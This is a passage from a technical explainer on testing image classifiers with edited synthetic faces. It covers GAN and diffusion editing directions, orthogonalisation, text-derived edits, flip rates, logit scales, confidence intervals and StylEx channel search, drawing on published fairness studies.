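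The corrected edit is weaker for the same step length. To raise the makeup score by 1, the tester needs a step of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, which adds (1, −0.75) to the code. Balakrishnan and colleagues include this adjustment in their procedure. If the overlap is c, a unit step has only √(1 − c²) of its original effect on the concept's score. With an overlap of 0.95, that fraction is 0.31, so matching the original edit takes a step more than three times as long, which may move the code into a region where the generator produces poor faces.

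A large overlap can also mean that the two labels describe nearly the same thing. Removing the lipstick direction from the heavy-makeup direction might leave only eyeshadow and foundation, and the edit would no longer test the classifier's response to heavy makeup as originally intended. This is another reason to decide beforehand what belongs to the concept.

Subtracting several unwanted properties one at a time can fail. If the beard and hair-length directions overlap, removing hair length second can bring back some of the beard. Balakrishnan and colleagues use QR factorisation, a standard matrix method, to build perpendicular directions that cover all the unwanted ones, and then subtract the concept's overlap with each. Their edits to shorten hair had also made faces look more masculine, and this correction made that effect much less apparent. The skin-colour edits hardly changed, because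 that direction was already almost perpendicular to the others.

Doubinsky and colleagues compared this correction with balancing, on a GAN trained on CelebA-HQ. They moved 2,000 codes along each direction and measured the change in a classifier's scores:

| Direction and method | Change in the target score | Change in the gender score |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses, random sample | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Glasses, random sample with orthogonalisation | 0.27 | 0.10 |
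| Glasses, balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Age, random sample | 0.15 | −0.31 |
| Age, random sample with orthogonalisation | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Age, balanced sample | 0.14 | −0.13 |

Without a correction, the age direction changed apparent gender about twice as much as it changed apparent age. Balancing and orthogonalisation both helped a great deal, with balancing working better for glasses and orthogonalisation slightly better for age. Balancing made little difference in StyleGAN's W space, where the uncorrected directions were already much less entangled. All of these scores come from the classifier that supplied the labels, so the remaining entanglement may be larger than it appears.

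### Why a fixed score can hide a visible change

Orthogonalisation holds the linear score n₂ · z fixed. The visible property can still change, because the score is only an estimate of how that property depends on the code.

One reason is that the generator is not linear. In the two-number example, let the true amount of "beardlessness" in the picture be

0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ + 0.2z₁²

If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, a linear fit will still return n₂ = (0.6, 0.8), because the squared term has no upward or downward trend. Starting from (0, 0), one step along d = (0.8, −0.6) fades the beard and leaves the linear part at zero, but the squared term adds 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128. Two steps add 0.512 in total, so doubling the edit quadruples the unwanted change.

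The estimate of n₂ can also be wrong. If the fitted beard direction is 10 degrees off, a unit step at right angles to it can still change the beard by sin 10°, or about 0.17. Orthogonalisation also doesn't prevent the edit from changing a property that the tester never labelled, such as earrings.

Shen and colleagues found that making a face older in StyleGAN's W space also added glasses, even though their directions for age and glasses were almost perpendicular. Orthogonalisation did not fix this, because it barely changed either direction. In the same generator's Z space, where the directions overlapped more, orthogonalisation did separate glasses from age in the example they show.

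Measurements by Doubinsky and colleagues also support this. A step along the uncorrected glasses direction changed the gender score by 0.34, while a step along the gender direction changed the glasses score by 0.09. The angle between the directions can't explain this nearly fourfold gap, because it is the same in both cases. The gender score is somewhat more responsive overall, moving by 0.50 along its own direction compared with 0.39 for glasses, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

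Orthogonalisation can also introduce new changes. When Shen and colleagues edited gender while holding the glasses and age scores fixed, part of the hair in one image merged with the background. They suggest that this happened because hair affects gender, and that adding a direction for the background might help. The tester has to inspect the decoded faces whichever method produced the direction.

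### Edits that depend on the face

A single direction may work for some faces but not others. Adding a beard to a face in profile might require a different change to the code than adding one to a face seen from the front. Zhuang, Koyejo and Schwing (2021), in *Enjoy Your Editing*, trained a neural network to compute a direction for each attribute from the starting code z. They report that this worked in cases where a single direction failed.

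They also learned the edits for all the attributes together. In each training step, they chose random changes for the attributes, edited the code and decoded it. A separate network then measured the attributes in the new image, and they compared these measurements with the requested values. The training therefore penalised an ageing edit that also added glasses if the requested glasses value had stayed the same. It also penalised unrealistic images and large changes in overall appearance. In their examples, faces grew older without gaining glasses, unlike faces edited with the method of Shen and colleagues.

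More flexible edits can also exploit errors in the classifier that guides them. *Wasserstein Loss for Semantic Editing in the Latent Space of GANs* (Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues, 2023) tested an existing method that learns edits from a classifier of latent codes. The task was to add one handwritten digit to an image that had one to three. The latent classifier detected an extra digit after every edit, but an image classifier detected one in only 32% of the images that began with one digit, 31% of those with two, and 64% of those with three. In the rest, the edited code changed the latent classifier's output as intended but decoded to essentially the same picture. The training rewarded the smallest change to the code that would alter the latent classifier's output, which is also how adversarial examples are made.

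Without using that classifier, the researchers' alternative learns a transformation that makes the edited codes, as a group, resemble the codes of images that have the attribute, while moving each code as little as possible. The image classifier then found the extra digit in 90%, 95% and 99% of the images. This failure rarely occurred with faces, but the tester should still confirm an edit from the decoded image, not the latent score.

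A single shared direction is usually better for a first test because it changes every face's code in the same way and other testers can reuse the vector. A face-dependent edit is worth the extra training if the shared direction visibly fails on many of the images that matter.

### Single StyleSpace channels

Editing in StyleSpace doesn't require fitting a boundary. In *StyleSpace Analysis* (2021), Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found that many individual scaling factors, or channels, in StyleGAN2 each control one localised feature. An edit to such a feature changes only one of the 9,088 channels.

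To find a channel for eye makeup, the tester can take a small set of faces that wear it and calculate how many standard deviations each channel's average in that set is from its average over many random faces. Channels with large differences are candidates, which the tester varies one at a time to see the result. With so many channels, some will differ by chance. If they varied independently and normally, the largest accidental difference in a set of 20 faces would be nearly 0.9 standard deviations, so a candidate's difference should exceed that by some margin.

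Single channels suit small, local features and cases where the tester has a few dozen examples instead of thousands of labels. They are a poor fit for age, which involves skin, hair and the shape of the face. A channel may also cover only part of the concept. If it changes only lip colour, the tester should describe the result as being about lipstick. The method also requires a generator with suitable channels, although in a diffusion autoencoder the dictionary directions that Bender and colleagues use can serve a similar purpose.

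### Directions derived from text

When a concept has no labels, a tester can work from a description of it. StyleCLIP, which Patashnik, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses CLIP to turn the description into a StyleSpace direction. CLIP consists of two networks, one that converts pictures into vectors and one that converts text into vectors. They are trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors.

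To build an edit for makeup, the tester uses CLIP to encode two phrases, such as "a face with makeup" and "a face", and subtracts the second vector from the first. The tester also changes each StyleSpace channel slightly in many generated images and records how CLIP's image vector changes. The edit combines the channels that shift the image vector in a direction similar to the text difference, leaving out those whose similarity falls below a threshold. A high threshold keeps few channels, so the edit changes fewer unrelated features but has a weaker effect on makeup.

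Deriving directions from text with CLIP is quick enough that a tester can try dozens of concepts in an afternoon. But CLIP replaces the labelling classifier and brings the same risks. If captions that mention makeup mostly accompany pictures of women, the makeup direction may also make faces look more feminine. The wording matters too, since "wearing makeup" and "heavy makeup" can select different channels. Text-derived directions are most useful for screening. If one produces a large response, it is worth collecting human labels and fitting a direction to those.

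*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of direction to test classifiers. The user types a list of attributes, and the system derives a direction for each one. It then searches for the combination of edit strengths that most changes the classifier's prediction while keeping the image similar to the original. This requires no labelled test set. It is a form of counterfactual search, because the search chooses how much of each attribute to add. To measure the response to makeup alone, a tester can instead choose the strength of the makeup edit in advance and set the other strengths to zero.

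### Written instructions to a diffusion model

GAN directions work best for subjects that look alike, such as aligned faces. A GAN may have no direction that replaces the grass with snow in a photograph of a dog on a lawn. LANCE (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) makes such edits by changing a caption. One model captions the photograph, a language model changes one element of the caption, and a text-to-image diffusion model redraws the photograph to match, preserving most of its layout. Newer editors, such as FLUX.1 Kontext (Black Forest Labs, 2025), edit a picture from an instruction and need no caption.

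Editing with a text instruction does not use a fixed direction, so the same instruction can produce different changes. "Add heavy makeup" may produce red lipstick on one face and dark eyeshadow on another, and a second run may give a different result. There is no edit strength α to increase in equal steps, so it is harder to tell whether a stronger edit produces a larger response from the classifier. The editing model might also smooth the skin or change the lighting, even though the instruction mentions neither. Testers can reduce these problems by using the same wording and settings throughout, making several versions of each edit, and having people check what changed. Text instructions are preferable for backgrounds, objects and weather, or for any concept that no available direction can produce. When a clean direction exists, it gives a more repeatable test.

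Other researchers are trying to recover editing directions for generators that work in many steps. In *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators*, Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues (2026) try this with flow models, which turn noise into an image by following a learned velocity at each moment. They train an encoder that maps every stage of this process into a larger space, where a single matrix describes the whole path from noise to image. They report finding meaningful editing directions in that space and applying them to images from the original model. A tester would first have to confirm that the linear version reproduces the original generator closely, since any discrepancy would add to the classifier's measured response.

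### Diffusion models with switchable concepts

A model can also have named concepts built in. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* describes C-VCE, a system whose denoising network has a middle layer with one entry for each concept, such as "smiling" or "young". During training, the network learns to predict these entries from a noisy image and to remove the noise when given the correct values from CelebA's labels.

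To edit a photograph, the system adds a moderate amount of noise and then removes it step by step with the chosen entry switched on or off. At each step, it predicts the noise twice, once with the switched concepts c′ and once with the concepts that the network infers for itself, and combines the two:

(1 + w) · ε(switched) − w · ε(inferred)

A larger w exaggerates the difference between the predictions and makes the edit stronger. When the researchers added smiles with w = 3, a separate classifier detected the change in 97.9% of faces.

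The system uses a mask to limit the edit to part of the image, and computes the mask from the gradient of a classifier's prediction. In a probe, the mask should come from a different classifier than the one under test. Otherwise, the edit would tend to appear where the tested classifier is already sensitive, and the result would depend on the sensitivity being measured.

An edit for a named concept may also change other features. When the researchers switched on "male", the model removed makeup but kept long hair, because CelebA includes enough men with long hair. They also tried to add beards to women, which are rare in CelebA. A separate classifier confirmed the change in only 1.3% of the C-VCE images, compared with 74.8% for an older diffusion method. The researchers consider the low rate an advantage because the older method produced beards with visible artefacts, while C-VCE left the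 faces largely unchanged.

This limitation is serious for a tester who needs to separate beards from gender. Images of bearded women would show whether a smile classifier responds to the beard itself, but C-VCE would leave photographs of women nearly unedited, so the measured response would be close to zero. C-VCE is better suited to concepts that CelebA labels and that occur across the groups being tested. Before running the classifier, the tester should have people check whether the edited faces show the concept and total the results separately for each group, because a high overall success rate can hide a group in which the edit almost never worked.

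## Measuring how the classifier responds

Testing an edit on a thousand faces gives a thousand changes in score, which the tester usually summarizes by the mean change and the share of faces whose predicted class changes. Either number can be close to zero even when the classifier responds strongly to the edit.

### The mean response and the flip rates

Denton and colleagues define the mean response of a classifier f to a direction d as

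S_f(d) = E_z[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

where E_z is the average over starting codes z. If the scores of three faces change by +0.11, +0.05 and −0.01, the mean response is +0.05.

Opposite responses cancel in this average. If adding makeup raises the smile score of every young face by 0.2 and lowers that of every old face by 0.2, the mean response is zero when half the faces are young. Averaging the absolute changes instead would give 0.2. Denton and colleagues mention this alternative but prefer the signed version because they are looking for systematic bias. The absolute version also stays above zero when the classifier ignores the concept, since almost any edit moves the score a little, so it is informative only when compared with the value for a control edit (a random or irrelevant edit of similar size). A histogram of the individual responses would show the two groups of faces and takes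 no extra computation.

Flip rates count changes in the predicted class. With a threshold c, which is 0.5 for the smile classifier, the two one-way rates are

F₀→₁(d) = P[f(G(z + d)) ≥ c, given f(G(z)) < c]

F₁→₀(d) = P[f(G(z + d)) < c, given f(G(z)) ≥ c]

F₀→₁ is the share of "not smiling" faces that become "smiling", and F₁→₀ is the share of "smiling" faces that become "not smiling". The two are best reported separately. If there are 100 faces in each class and an edit flips 12 in each direction, the number of "smiling" faces stays at 100, so a net count would show no effect even though 12% of the predictions changed.

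A flip rate depends on how many images start near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an edit adds exactly 0.05 to every score, so that only faces scoring between 0.45 and 0.50 flip. If that range contains 2% of the "not smiling" faces in a set of posed portraits and 20% of those in a set of candid snapshots, the flip rates are 2% and 20%, even though the response is the same for every face. Moving the threshold has a similar effect because different faces then lie close to it. Balakrishnan and colleagues, for example, found that a threshold of 0.8 rather than 0.5 minimised their gender classifiers' overall error. Comparing flip rates between classifiers or image sets is therefore unsafe without also comparing the unedited scores.

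A flip also doesn't show which prediction was wrong. If the edit didn't change the mouth, one of the two predictions must be wrong, but it may be the one for the unedited face.

### Probabilities and pre-sigmoid scores

Most classifiers with two classes first compute an unbounded number, the logit ℓ, and then squeeze it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and 0.95 corresponds to about 2.94.

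The same change in the logit can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. In the invented example where makeup raised a smile score from 0.46 to 0.57, the logit rose by 0.44. The same rise would take a score of 0.95 only to 0.97. A mean response in probabilities therefore depends mostly on faces the classifier was unsure about. If the classifier is very confident about nearly every face, its mean response can be tiny even though the edit shifts every logit.

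Denton and colleagues repeated their analysis on faces that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 and found larger responses, with larger differences between attributes. Some of that increase would appear even if the edit moved every logit by the same amount, because the sigmoid is steepest near a score of 0.5.

Logits are better for finding out whether a classifier uses a concept at all, and probabilities or flip rates are better for finding out whether this matters to its users. An edit that moves a logit from −9 to −6 shows that the classifier responds to the concept, but the probability stays below 0.3%, so users wouldn't notice. Logits have no common scale across classifiers. Doubling all of a classifier's logits doubles its response without changing any prediction at a threshold of 0.5, so testers should divide each response by the spread of that classifier's logits on unedited images before comparing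 classifiers. A tester who receives only probabilities can convert them to logits with the logarithm above, unless the service has rounded them to 0 or 1.

### Results for the smile classifier

Denton and colleagues tested a smile classifier, a convolutional network that correctly classified 89.3% of CelebA photographs. They generated the test faces with a progressive GAN, which learns to make small pictures before larger ones. They fitted each attribute direction, a vector of length 1, to 800 codes per class. The starting codes were drawn at random, so all the test faces were synthetic. They then moved each code along a direction by between −1 and +1.

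The flip rates below are for adding the attribute. The error rates come from tests on real photographs with and without that attribute.

| | Heavy makeup | Goatee |
|---|---|---|
| "Not smiling" became "smiling" after the edit | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| "Smiling" became "not smiling" after the edit | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Non-smiling photographs classified as smiling, with the attribute | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| Non-smiling photographs classified as smiling, without it | 12.3% | 14.7% |
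| Smiling photographs missed, with the attribute | 4.1% | 13.0% |
| Smiling photographs missed, without it | 9.8% | 6.7% |

In both the edited images and the photographs, makeup goes with more "smiling" predictions and a goatee with fewer. The sizes of these effects are not comparable, because the photographs show different people with and without makeup, while the probe changes one face and counts only predictions that cross the threshold.

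The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the makeup direction sometimes changed beards too. A classifier that responded only to beards could therefore produce both results.

Error rates can also fail to show the direction of an effect. The classifier wrongly found smiles more often in photographs of people not labelled "Young" than in photographs of people with that label (17.7% compared with 13.4%), and it also missed real smiles more often (8.2% compared with 6.5%). These rates show that it is less accurate on older faces, but not whether ageing a face would raise or lower its smile score, which a probe can measure directly.

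The second version of the paper, the source of these results, reports no control with random directions. To check stability, Denton and colleagues took pairs of codes whose faces the classifier called "smiling" and picked new codes on the line between them. The classifier also called 98% of the new faces "smiling", and the result was the same for "not smiling". But if a flat boundary separates the two classes in the latent space, every point between two codes on one side is also on that side, so the check would succeed even if a step in a random direction changed the classifier's label for many faces.

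A rough calculation suggests that the missing control matters. If the boundary is flat and divides the codes in half, and the 128 entries of each code follow a standard normal distribution, a random step of length 1 would typically flip about 5% of the faces in one class. About one random direction in 13 would flip at least 12.4%. The real classifier may not behave like this, and chance alone would not usually make two named attributes shift predictions in the same directions as they do on photographs. Still, the 12.4% should be compared with the flip rate for random directions rather than with zero.

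### When flip rates and error gaps disagree

A lower flip rate does not guarantee more equal treatment. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to change sex-related facial features, such as beards and jawlines, in photographs from the face datasets CelebA and LFW. They kept only the pairs of original and edited photographs that at least three of five annotators accepted, which left 230 of 720 from CelebA and 144 of 632 from LFW. They measured the two-way flip rate, the share of pairs in which the predicted class changed in either direction.

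They then trained new classifiers with a penalty for responding differently to an original image and its edited version. They also measured each classifier's error gap on the real test photographs, which is the largest difference in prediction rates between men and women with the same true label.

| Classifier | Training | Flip rate | Error gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 |
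| Blond hair (CelebA) | With penalty | 2.5% | 51.0 |
| Smiling (LFW) | Ordinary | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| Smiling (LFW) | With penalty | 9.2% | 8.7 |

The flip rates fell by half or more while the gaps grew slightly. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex in the photographs but which the edit is meant to leave unchanged. A classifier can stop responding to jawlines and still depend on hair, and a probe that holds hair fixed will not detect that dependence. A developer who uses a flip rate as a training target should therefore keep measuring errors on real photographs.

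### How precise the numbers are

Denton and colleagues do not report how many faces they edited. Suppose that 1,000 of them started as "not smiling" and 124 flipped. The standard error of a share p measured on n independent images is √(p(1 − p)/n), so

√(0.124 × 0.876 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0104

and the 95% interval is 12.4% ± 1.96 × 1.04%, or about 10.4% to 14.4%. With only 100 such faces, it would run from about 6% to 19%. The relevant n is the number of faces that started in the class, not the total number edited. The 18.1% flip rate that Jung and colleagues found on 144 pairs has an interval of about 12% to 24%.

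This formula fails when flips are rare. If none of 50 faces flips, it gives an interval of zero width. In that case, the Wilson interval, which Balakrishnan and colleagues use for their error rates, runs from 0% to about 7%.

The standard error of a mean response is the standard deviation of the individual responses divided by √n. Comparing each face with its own edited version makes this error much smaller. Suppose the smile scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, but the responses have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 1,000 faces, the standard error is about 0.005. Comparing 1,000 faces with makeup to 1,000 unrelated faces without it would give a standard error of about 0.018. For the same reason, a tester comparing two edits should apply both to the same starting codes.

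Edited versions of the same face are not independent images. Balakrishnan and colleagues made eight images from each of 1,000 starting codes and kept 5,335 for their main analysis after removing unrealistic faces, ambiguous faces and children. Confidence intervals for data like these should be computed by resampling the starting codes, keeping each code's images together. Treating all 5,335 images as independent would usually make the estimate look more certain than it is.

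All these intervals cover only sampling error, which is how much the result would vary with another draw of starting codes, given the same generator, direction and classifier. A different set of 800 labelled photographs would have given a somewhat different makeup direction, and a retrained GAN or smile classifier could shift the result further. To include the direction's uncertainty, the tester can refit it on resampled labelled codes and repeat the whole measurement. If the makeup edit also removes beards, testing more faces will make the estimate more precise but won't separate the effect of makeup from the effect of removing beards.

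Testing many concepts can also produce false positives. A tester who probes a smile classifier with CelebA's other 39 labels should expect about two 95% intervals to exclude zero by chance, even if the classifier responds to none of those concepts.

### Why one step is not one unit of a concept

The heavy makeup and goatee edits each had a largest flip rate of 12.4%, but the classifier may not be equally sensitive to both. Each edit moved the latent code by the same distance, which may not change the face by the same amount. For example, the makeup edit might turn a bare face into a heavily made-up one, while the goatee edit might add only stubble. In that case, the classifier would be more sensitive to facial hair.

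Some attributes need larger edits to the latent code than others. Balakrishnan and colleagues set the range for each attribute by trial and error, measuring position by the score of the attribute's linear model. They used scores from −1.75 to 1.75 to go from male to female, and from −1.5 to 1.7 to go from pale to dark skin. Going from short to medium hair took only −0.5 to 0, a seventh of the range for gender. An equal step for every attribute would have produced either barely visible changes in gender or extreme changes in hair.

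The tester edits each code at several strengths α and plots the mean response against α, which is more informative than measuring a single step. For the five attributes that Denton and colleagues plotted, the curves were roughly straight between −1 and +1, so a slope would summarise them well. If a curve for makeup stays flat and then jumps, it could mean that the classifier reacts only to heavy makeup, or that the faces become unrealistic at that strength. The tester can distinguish these by looking at the pictures.

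Strong edits can damage the image, so the top end of a response curve may measure how the classifier reacts to damaged pictures. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* plots the share of faces in which an edit succeeded against several measures of image error. For the older diffusion method in that comparison, a standard measure of how unrealistic images look rose sharply as the success rate approached 100%. Edits can also be too weak. In the representation that Bender and colleagues edit, fixed steps of 1 or less barely changed the image, while steps of 5 or more left the range of the data. Instead of using fixed steps, they move each component to the edge of the range observed in real images.

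A curve still has latent distance on its horizontal axis. To replace it with something people can see, the tester asks raters how much makeup each face wears before and after the edit, and computes

response per unit of rated change = mean response / mean change in rating

Suppose a makeup edit raises the smile score by 0.06 and the makeup rating by 1.5 levels, while a beard edit lowers the smile score by 0.04 and raises the beard rating by 0.5 levels. The makeup edit changes the score more in total, but the beard edit changes it more per rating level (−0.08, compared with 0.04 for makeup).

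Balakrishnan and colleagues ignored the intended strength of each edit and used human ratings of the edited image instead, even when these contradicted the edit. For example, people saw one face as male although the generator was meant to make it female. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much the log odds of a classification error changed with each rated attribute.

Ratings do not solve the problem completely, because one level of makeup on a questionnaire may not be as large a change in appearance as one level of beard. The ratio also becomes unstable when the rated change is near zero, so a tester should divide the averages, as above, instead of averaging a ratio for each face. If raters hardly notice the edit, the tester should conclude that it failed.

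### Slopes across several edit strengths

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, reduced a response curve to one number to compare many labels. They tested image-labelling services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Clarifai, which return labels such as "nurse" or "scientist". Their test set began with 64,500 web images of people in 129 occupations. An encoder–decoder network changed the apparent gender of the face nearest the centre of each picture while holding other attributes, such as age and smiling, at fixed values. They pasted back only the altered skin, so hair, clothing and background stayed the same.

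The slope for one label takes four steps to compute:

1. Make seven versions of every picture, evenly spaced from −2 (most feminine) to +2 (most masculine), with 0 as neutral.
2. At each setting, find the share of pictures that receive the label.
3. Divide each share by the share at 0, so that the neutral value is 1.
4. Fit a straight line to the seven values by least squares. Its slope is the result.

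Google's slope for "nurse" was −0.073. If the neutral faces had received that label in 10% of pictures, the line would fall from about 11.5% at the feminine end to 8.5% at the masculine end. Some of the other slopes were larger:

| Label | Amazon | Google | IBM | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −0.031 | −0.073 | −0.046 | – |
| Secretary | – | −0.140 | – | −0.273 |
| Model | – | −0.261 | – | −0.211 |
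| Scientist | – | – | 0.254 | 0.070 |

A dash means that the paper lists no slope for that label. It lists only slopes steeper than 0.03 with a p-value below 0.001, so gender may still have affected a label marked with a dash. The steepest listed slope for gender was 0.342, for Clarifai's "film director". Joo and Kärkkäinen made a similar series for race, with five versions of each picture, and found the services less sensitive to race than to gender overall. They suggest that the skewed representation of men and women in web pictures caused part of the gender pattern. In their own search results, 86% of the people shown as nurses were women.

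Each slope is relative to the neutral share, so it doesn't show how common the label is. A label that goes from 0.10% to 0.15% of pictures gets the same slope as one that goes from 20% to 30%, though the second change affects 200 times as many pictures. Each slope should therefore be reported with its neutral share. Pictures that gain the label also still cancel out those that lose it, because the method counts only how many pictures have the label at each setting.

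The range of the edit matters too, because the network was trained on values from −1 to 1 and four of the seven settings lay outside that range. Those four carry about 93% of the weight in the fitted slope. Joo and Kärkkäinen say the pictures still looked natural, but refitting the line to the inner settings would be a useful check. They counted labels instead of averaging the services' confidence scores, and they note in the preprint that using the scores made little difference. All of the slopes describe the services as they were in 2020.

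### Necessity and sufficiency scores

One-way flip rates mix faces that already have the attribute with faces that lack it. Adding makeup to a heavily made-up face may change little, which lowers the average. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, define two scores that separate these cases:

- Necessity is the probability that a positive prediction becomes negative when the attribute is removed, among images that have the attribute and a positive prediction.
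- Sufficiency is the probability that a negative prediction becomes positive when the attribute is added, among images that lack the attribute and have a negative prediction.

For example, suppose 62% of the "not smiling" faces wear no makeup and all the flips to "smiling" happen among them. A pooled flip rate of 12.4% would then correspond to a sufficiency of 12.4 / 62, or 20%. This means only that adding makeup is enough to change the prediction for one in five of these faces, which is a weaker claim than the name "sufficiency" suggests.

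Alipour and colleagues applied the scores to a classifier trained on CelebA's "Attractive" label, which reflects the annotators' taste. They edited 200 faces from StyleGAN2 along six attributes, using a small network that computes a new code for each face. They simplified the definitions by treating each attribute's value before the edit as its default, so they did not separate faces with makeup from faces without it. The reported scores are in effect one-way flip rates for increasing or decreasing each attribute.

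Increasing makeup, blond hair or youth was most likely to change the classifier's label from "unattractive" to "attractive". Increasing baldness, moustaches or maleness was most likely to do the reverse. The paper charts the scores without giving exact values. The 200 faces were split between two classes. If the classes were equal in size, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little.

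They also tested the scores on a model whose workings they knew, a logistic regression that predicted attractiveness from attribute values. Its weights for maleness, moustaches and baldness were negative, and increasing those attributes did most to remove a positive prediction. Youth and makeup had high positive weights, and increasing those two attributes did most to produce one. The scores can therefore recover known influences, but this is a weak test of the edits because the attribute values came from a classifier trained on the same CelebA labels that guided the editing network. An edit that changed both makeup and hair could pass the test if that classifier detected only the makeup. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not effectively separate the effects of different attributes.

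## Finding what the classifier responds to, then naming it

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) found that eye makeup was correlated with a classifier's predictions of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The classifier makes these predictions from photographs of the outer eye. A tester listing the features it might use would probably start with pale inner eyelids, which doctors look for, and would be unlikely to include eye makeup.

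A probe that starts from a named concept gives no information about concepts missing from the tester's list. Making the list longer helps only up to a point. CelebA has no label for lighting or skin texture, and some cues have no everyday name. The alternative is to run the procedure in reverse:

1. Edit images along many directions without deciding what any of them means.
2. Run the classifier on the results and keep the directions that change its output most.
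3. Look at the edited images.
4. Name what changed.

Finding what the classifier responds to before naming it can reveal cues that nobody suspected, provided that the generator can produce them. However, someone then has to compare pairs of images to work out what the edit changed, whereas in a makeup probe the tester defines makeup before seeing any results.

### How StylEx trains its generator

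*Explaining in Style* introduced StylEx in 2021. StylEx searches the individual channels of StyleSpace. It first trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with an encoder, using the output of the classifier under test, so that some channels control the details the classifier uses.

The encoder E turns each training photograph x into a code. The generator receives this code along with the classifier's output C(x) and produces a reconstruction, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)). Training minimises the sum of four losses:

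- The adversarial loss penalises images that a competing network can tell apart from photographs.
- Path regularisation, a standard part of StyleGAN2, encourages steps of equal length in the code to change the image by similar amounts.
- The reconstruction loss adds the pixel difference between x and x′, their LPIPS distance, and the difference between the codes E(x) and E(x′).
- The classifier loss penalises a difference between the classifier's outputs on x and x′.

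The classifier loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)], which is zero when the two outputs are the same and grows quickly as they move apart. If a photograph scores 0.80 and its reconstruction 0.70, the loss is about 0.03. If the reconstruction scores 0.30, the loss is about 0.58. The loss is therefore large when the generator leaves out a small sign of disease, even if nearly every pixel is right.

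In principle, the generator could also lower this loss by adding adversarial noise that restores the score. The other losses discourage this but do not rule it out, so it matters what the edits look like. For the retinal classifier, the researchers named the four most influential attributes "exudates", "cotton wool", "hemorrhages" and "clustered exudates", all of which are visible signs of disease. This suggests the generator had learned to draw real features.

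### Searching the channels

The search procedure, AttFind, looks for channels that raise the score of a chosen class. For the class "young", it works as follows:

1. Take a set of faces that the classifier does not call "young".
2. Raise and lower each channel in each face, decode the results, and record the change in the logit for "young".
3. Average the changes over the faces. Ignore any channel for which raising and lowering it both increase the average, then select the channel and direction with the largest increase.
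4. Remove the faces whose logit rose by more than a set threshold under the selected edit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no faces are left or the list is long enough.

AttFind keeps its list of edits varied by dropping the faces that each selected edit affects. Suppose the classifier labels 100 faces "old". Removing glasses raises the "young" logit by 2 on the 50 faces that have them, and thinning the frames raises it by 1.6 on the same 50. Darkening grey hair raises it by 2 on 30 of the other faces. The average effects over all 100 faces are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so ranking by average would put both glasses edits above the hair edit. AttFind selects the removal of glasses first and drops those 50 faces. On the remaining 50, darkening the hair has an average effect of 1.2 and thinning the frames has none, so AttFind selects the hair edit next.

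The same step leaves a shortcut off the list if it affects only faces that an earlier edit has already removed, however strongly the classifier responds to it. A tester looking for shortcuts should therefore also keep the ranking from the first round, before any faces are removed.

The first round of the search edits each of 1,000 images on 9,088 channels in two directions, which means decoding about 18 million images. Later rounds can reuse those results, because the effect of an edit on a given image does not depend on which channels are already on the list.

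Selecting the largest of thousands of averages also tends to overstate its effect. Suppose the search uses 100 images and the responses to each edit have a standard deviation of 0.15, so each average has a standard error of 0.015. Even if no channel had a real effect, the largest of 9,088 independent averages would typically be nearly four standard errors above zero, or about 0.06. The tester should measure the selected edits again on images not used in the search.

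*Explaining in Style* compares AttFind with the method of Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, which selects channels whose values differ most between two labelled groups. For each way of choosing channels, the researchers changed up to ten of them together in 1,000 random images and counted how often the prediction flipped:

| Classifier | Label differences, ordinary generator | AttFind, ordinary generator | AttFind, generator trained with the classifier |
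|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

With an ordinary generator, choosing channels by their effect on the gender classifier raised the flip rate from 14.3% to 82.7%. A channel can differ sharply between photographs of men and women and still have little effect on the classifier, which is a good reason not to choose test concepts from labels alone. Training the generator with the classifier also made a large difference for wild cats and leaves.

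These flip rates are not comparable with those for a single concept, because ten edits can change much of a picture and a flip does not show which of them mattered. For cats and dogs, flipping 94% of the images required editing 40 channels, which is close to turning one animal into the other.

### What people saw in the edits

The researchers tested whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could recognise the edits. Each worker saw two animations of the same edit, then chose which of two further animations showed that edit again. Guessing would be right half the time. With the StylEx channels, workers were right 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98% for perceived age, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for leaves. With channels chosen by label differences, the figures were 78%, 85%, 65% and 91%, in the same order.

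A different group used one to four words to describe "the single most prominent attribute" that changed. For all but one of the StylEx channels, all the descriptions shared a word. This was true of fewer than half of the channels chosen by label differences. The researchers used only faces and pets for this task because the workers would know words for their features. Untrained people might have had much more trouble describing retinas.

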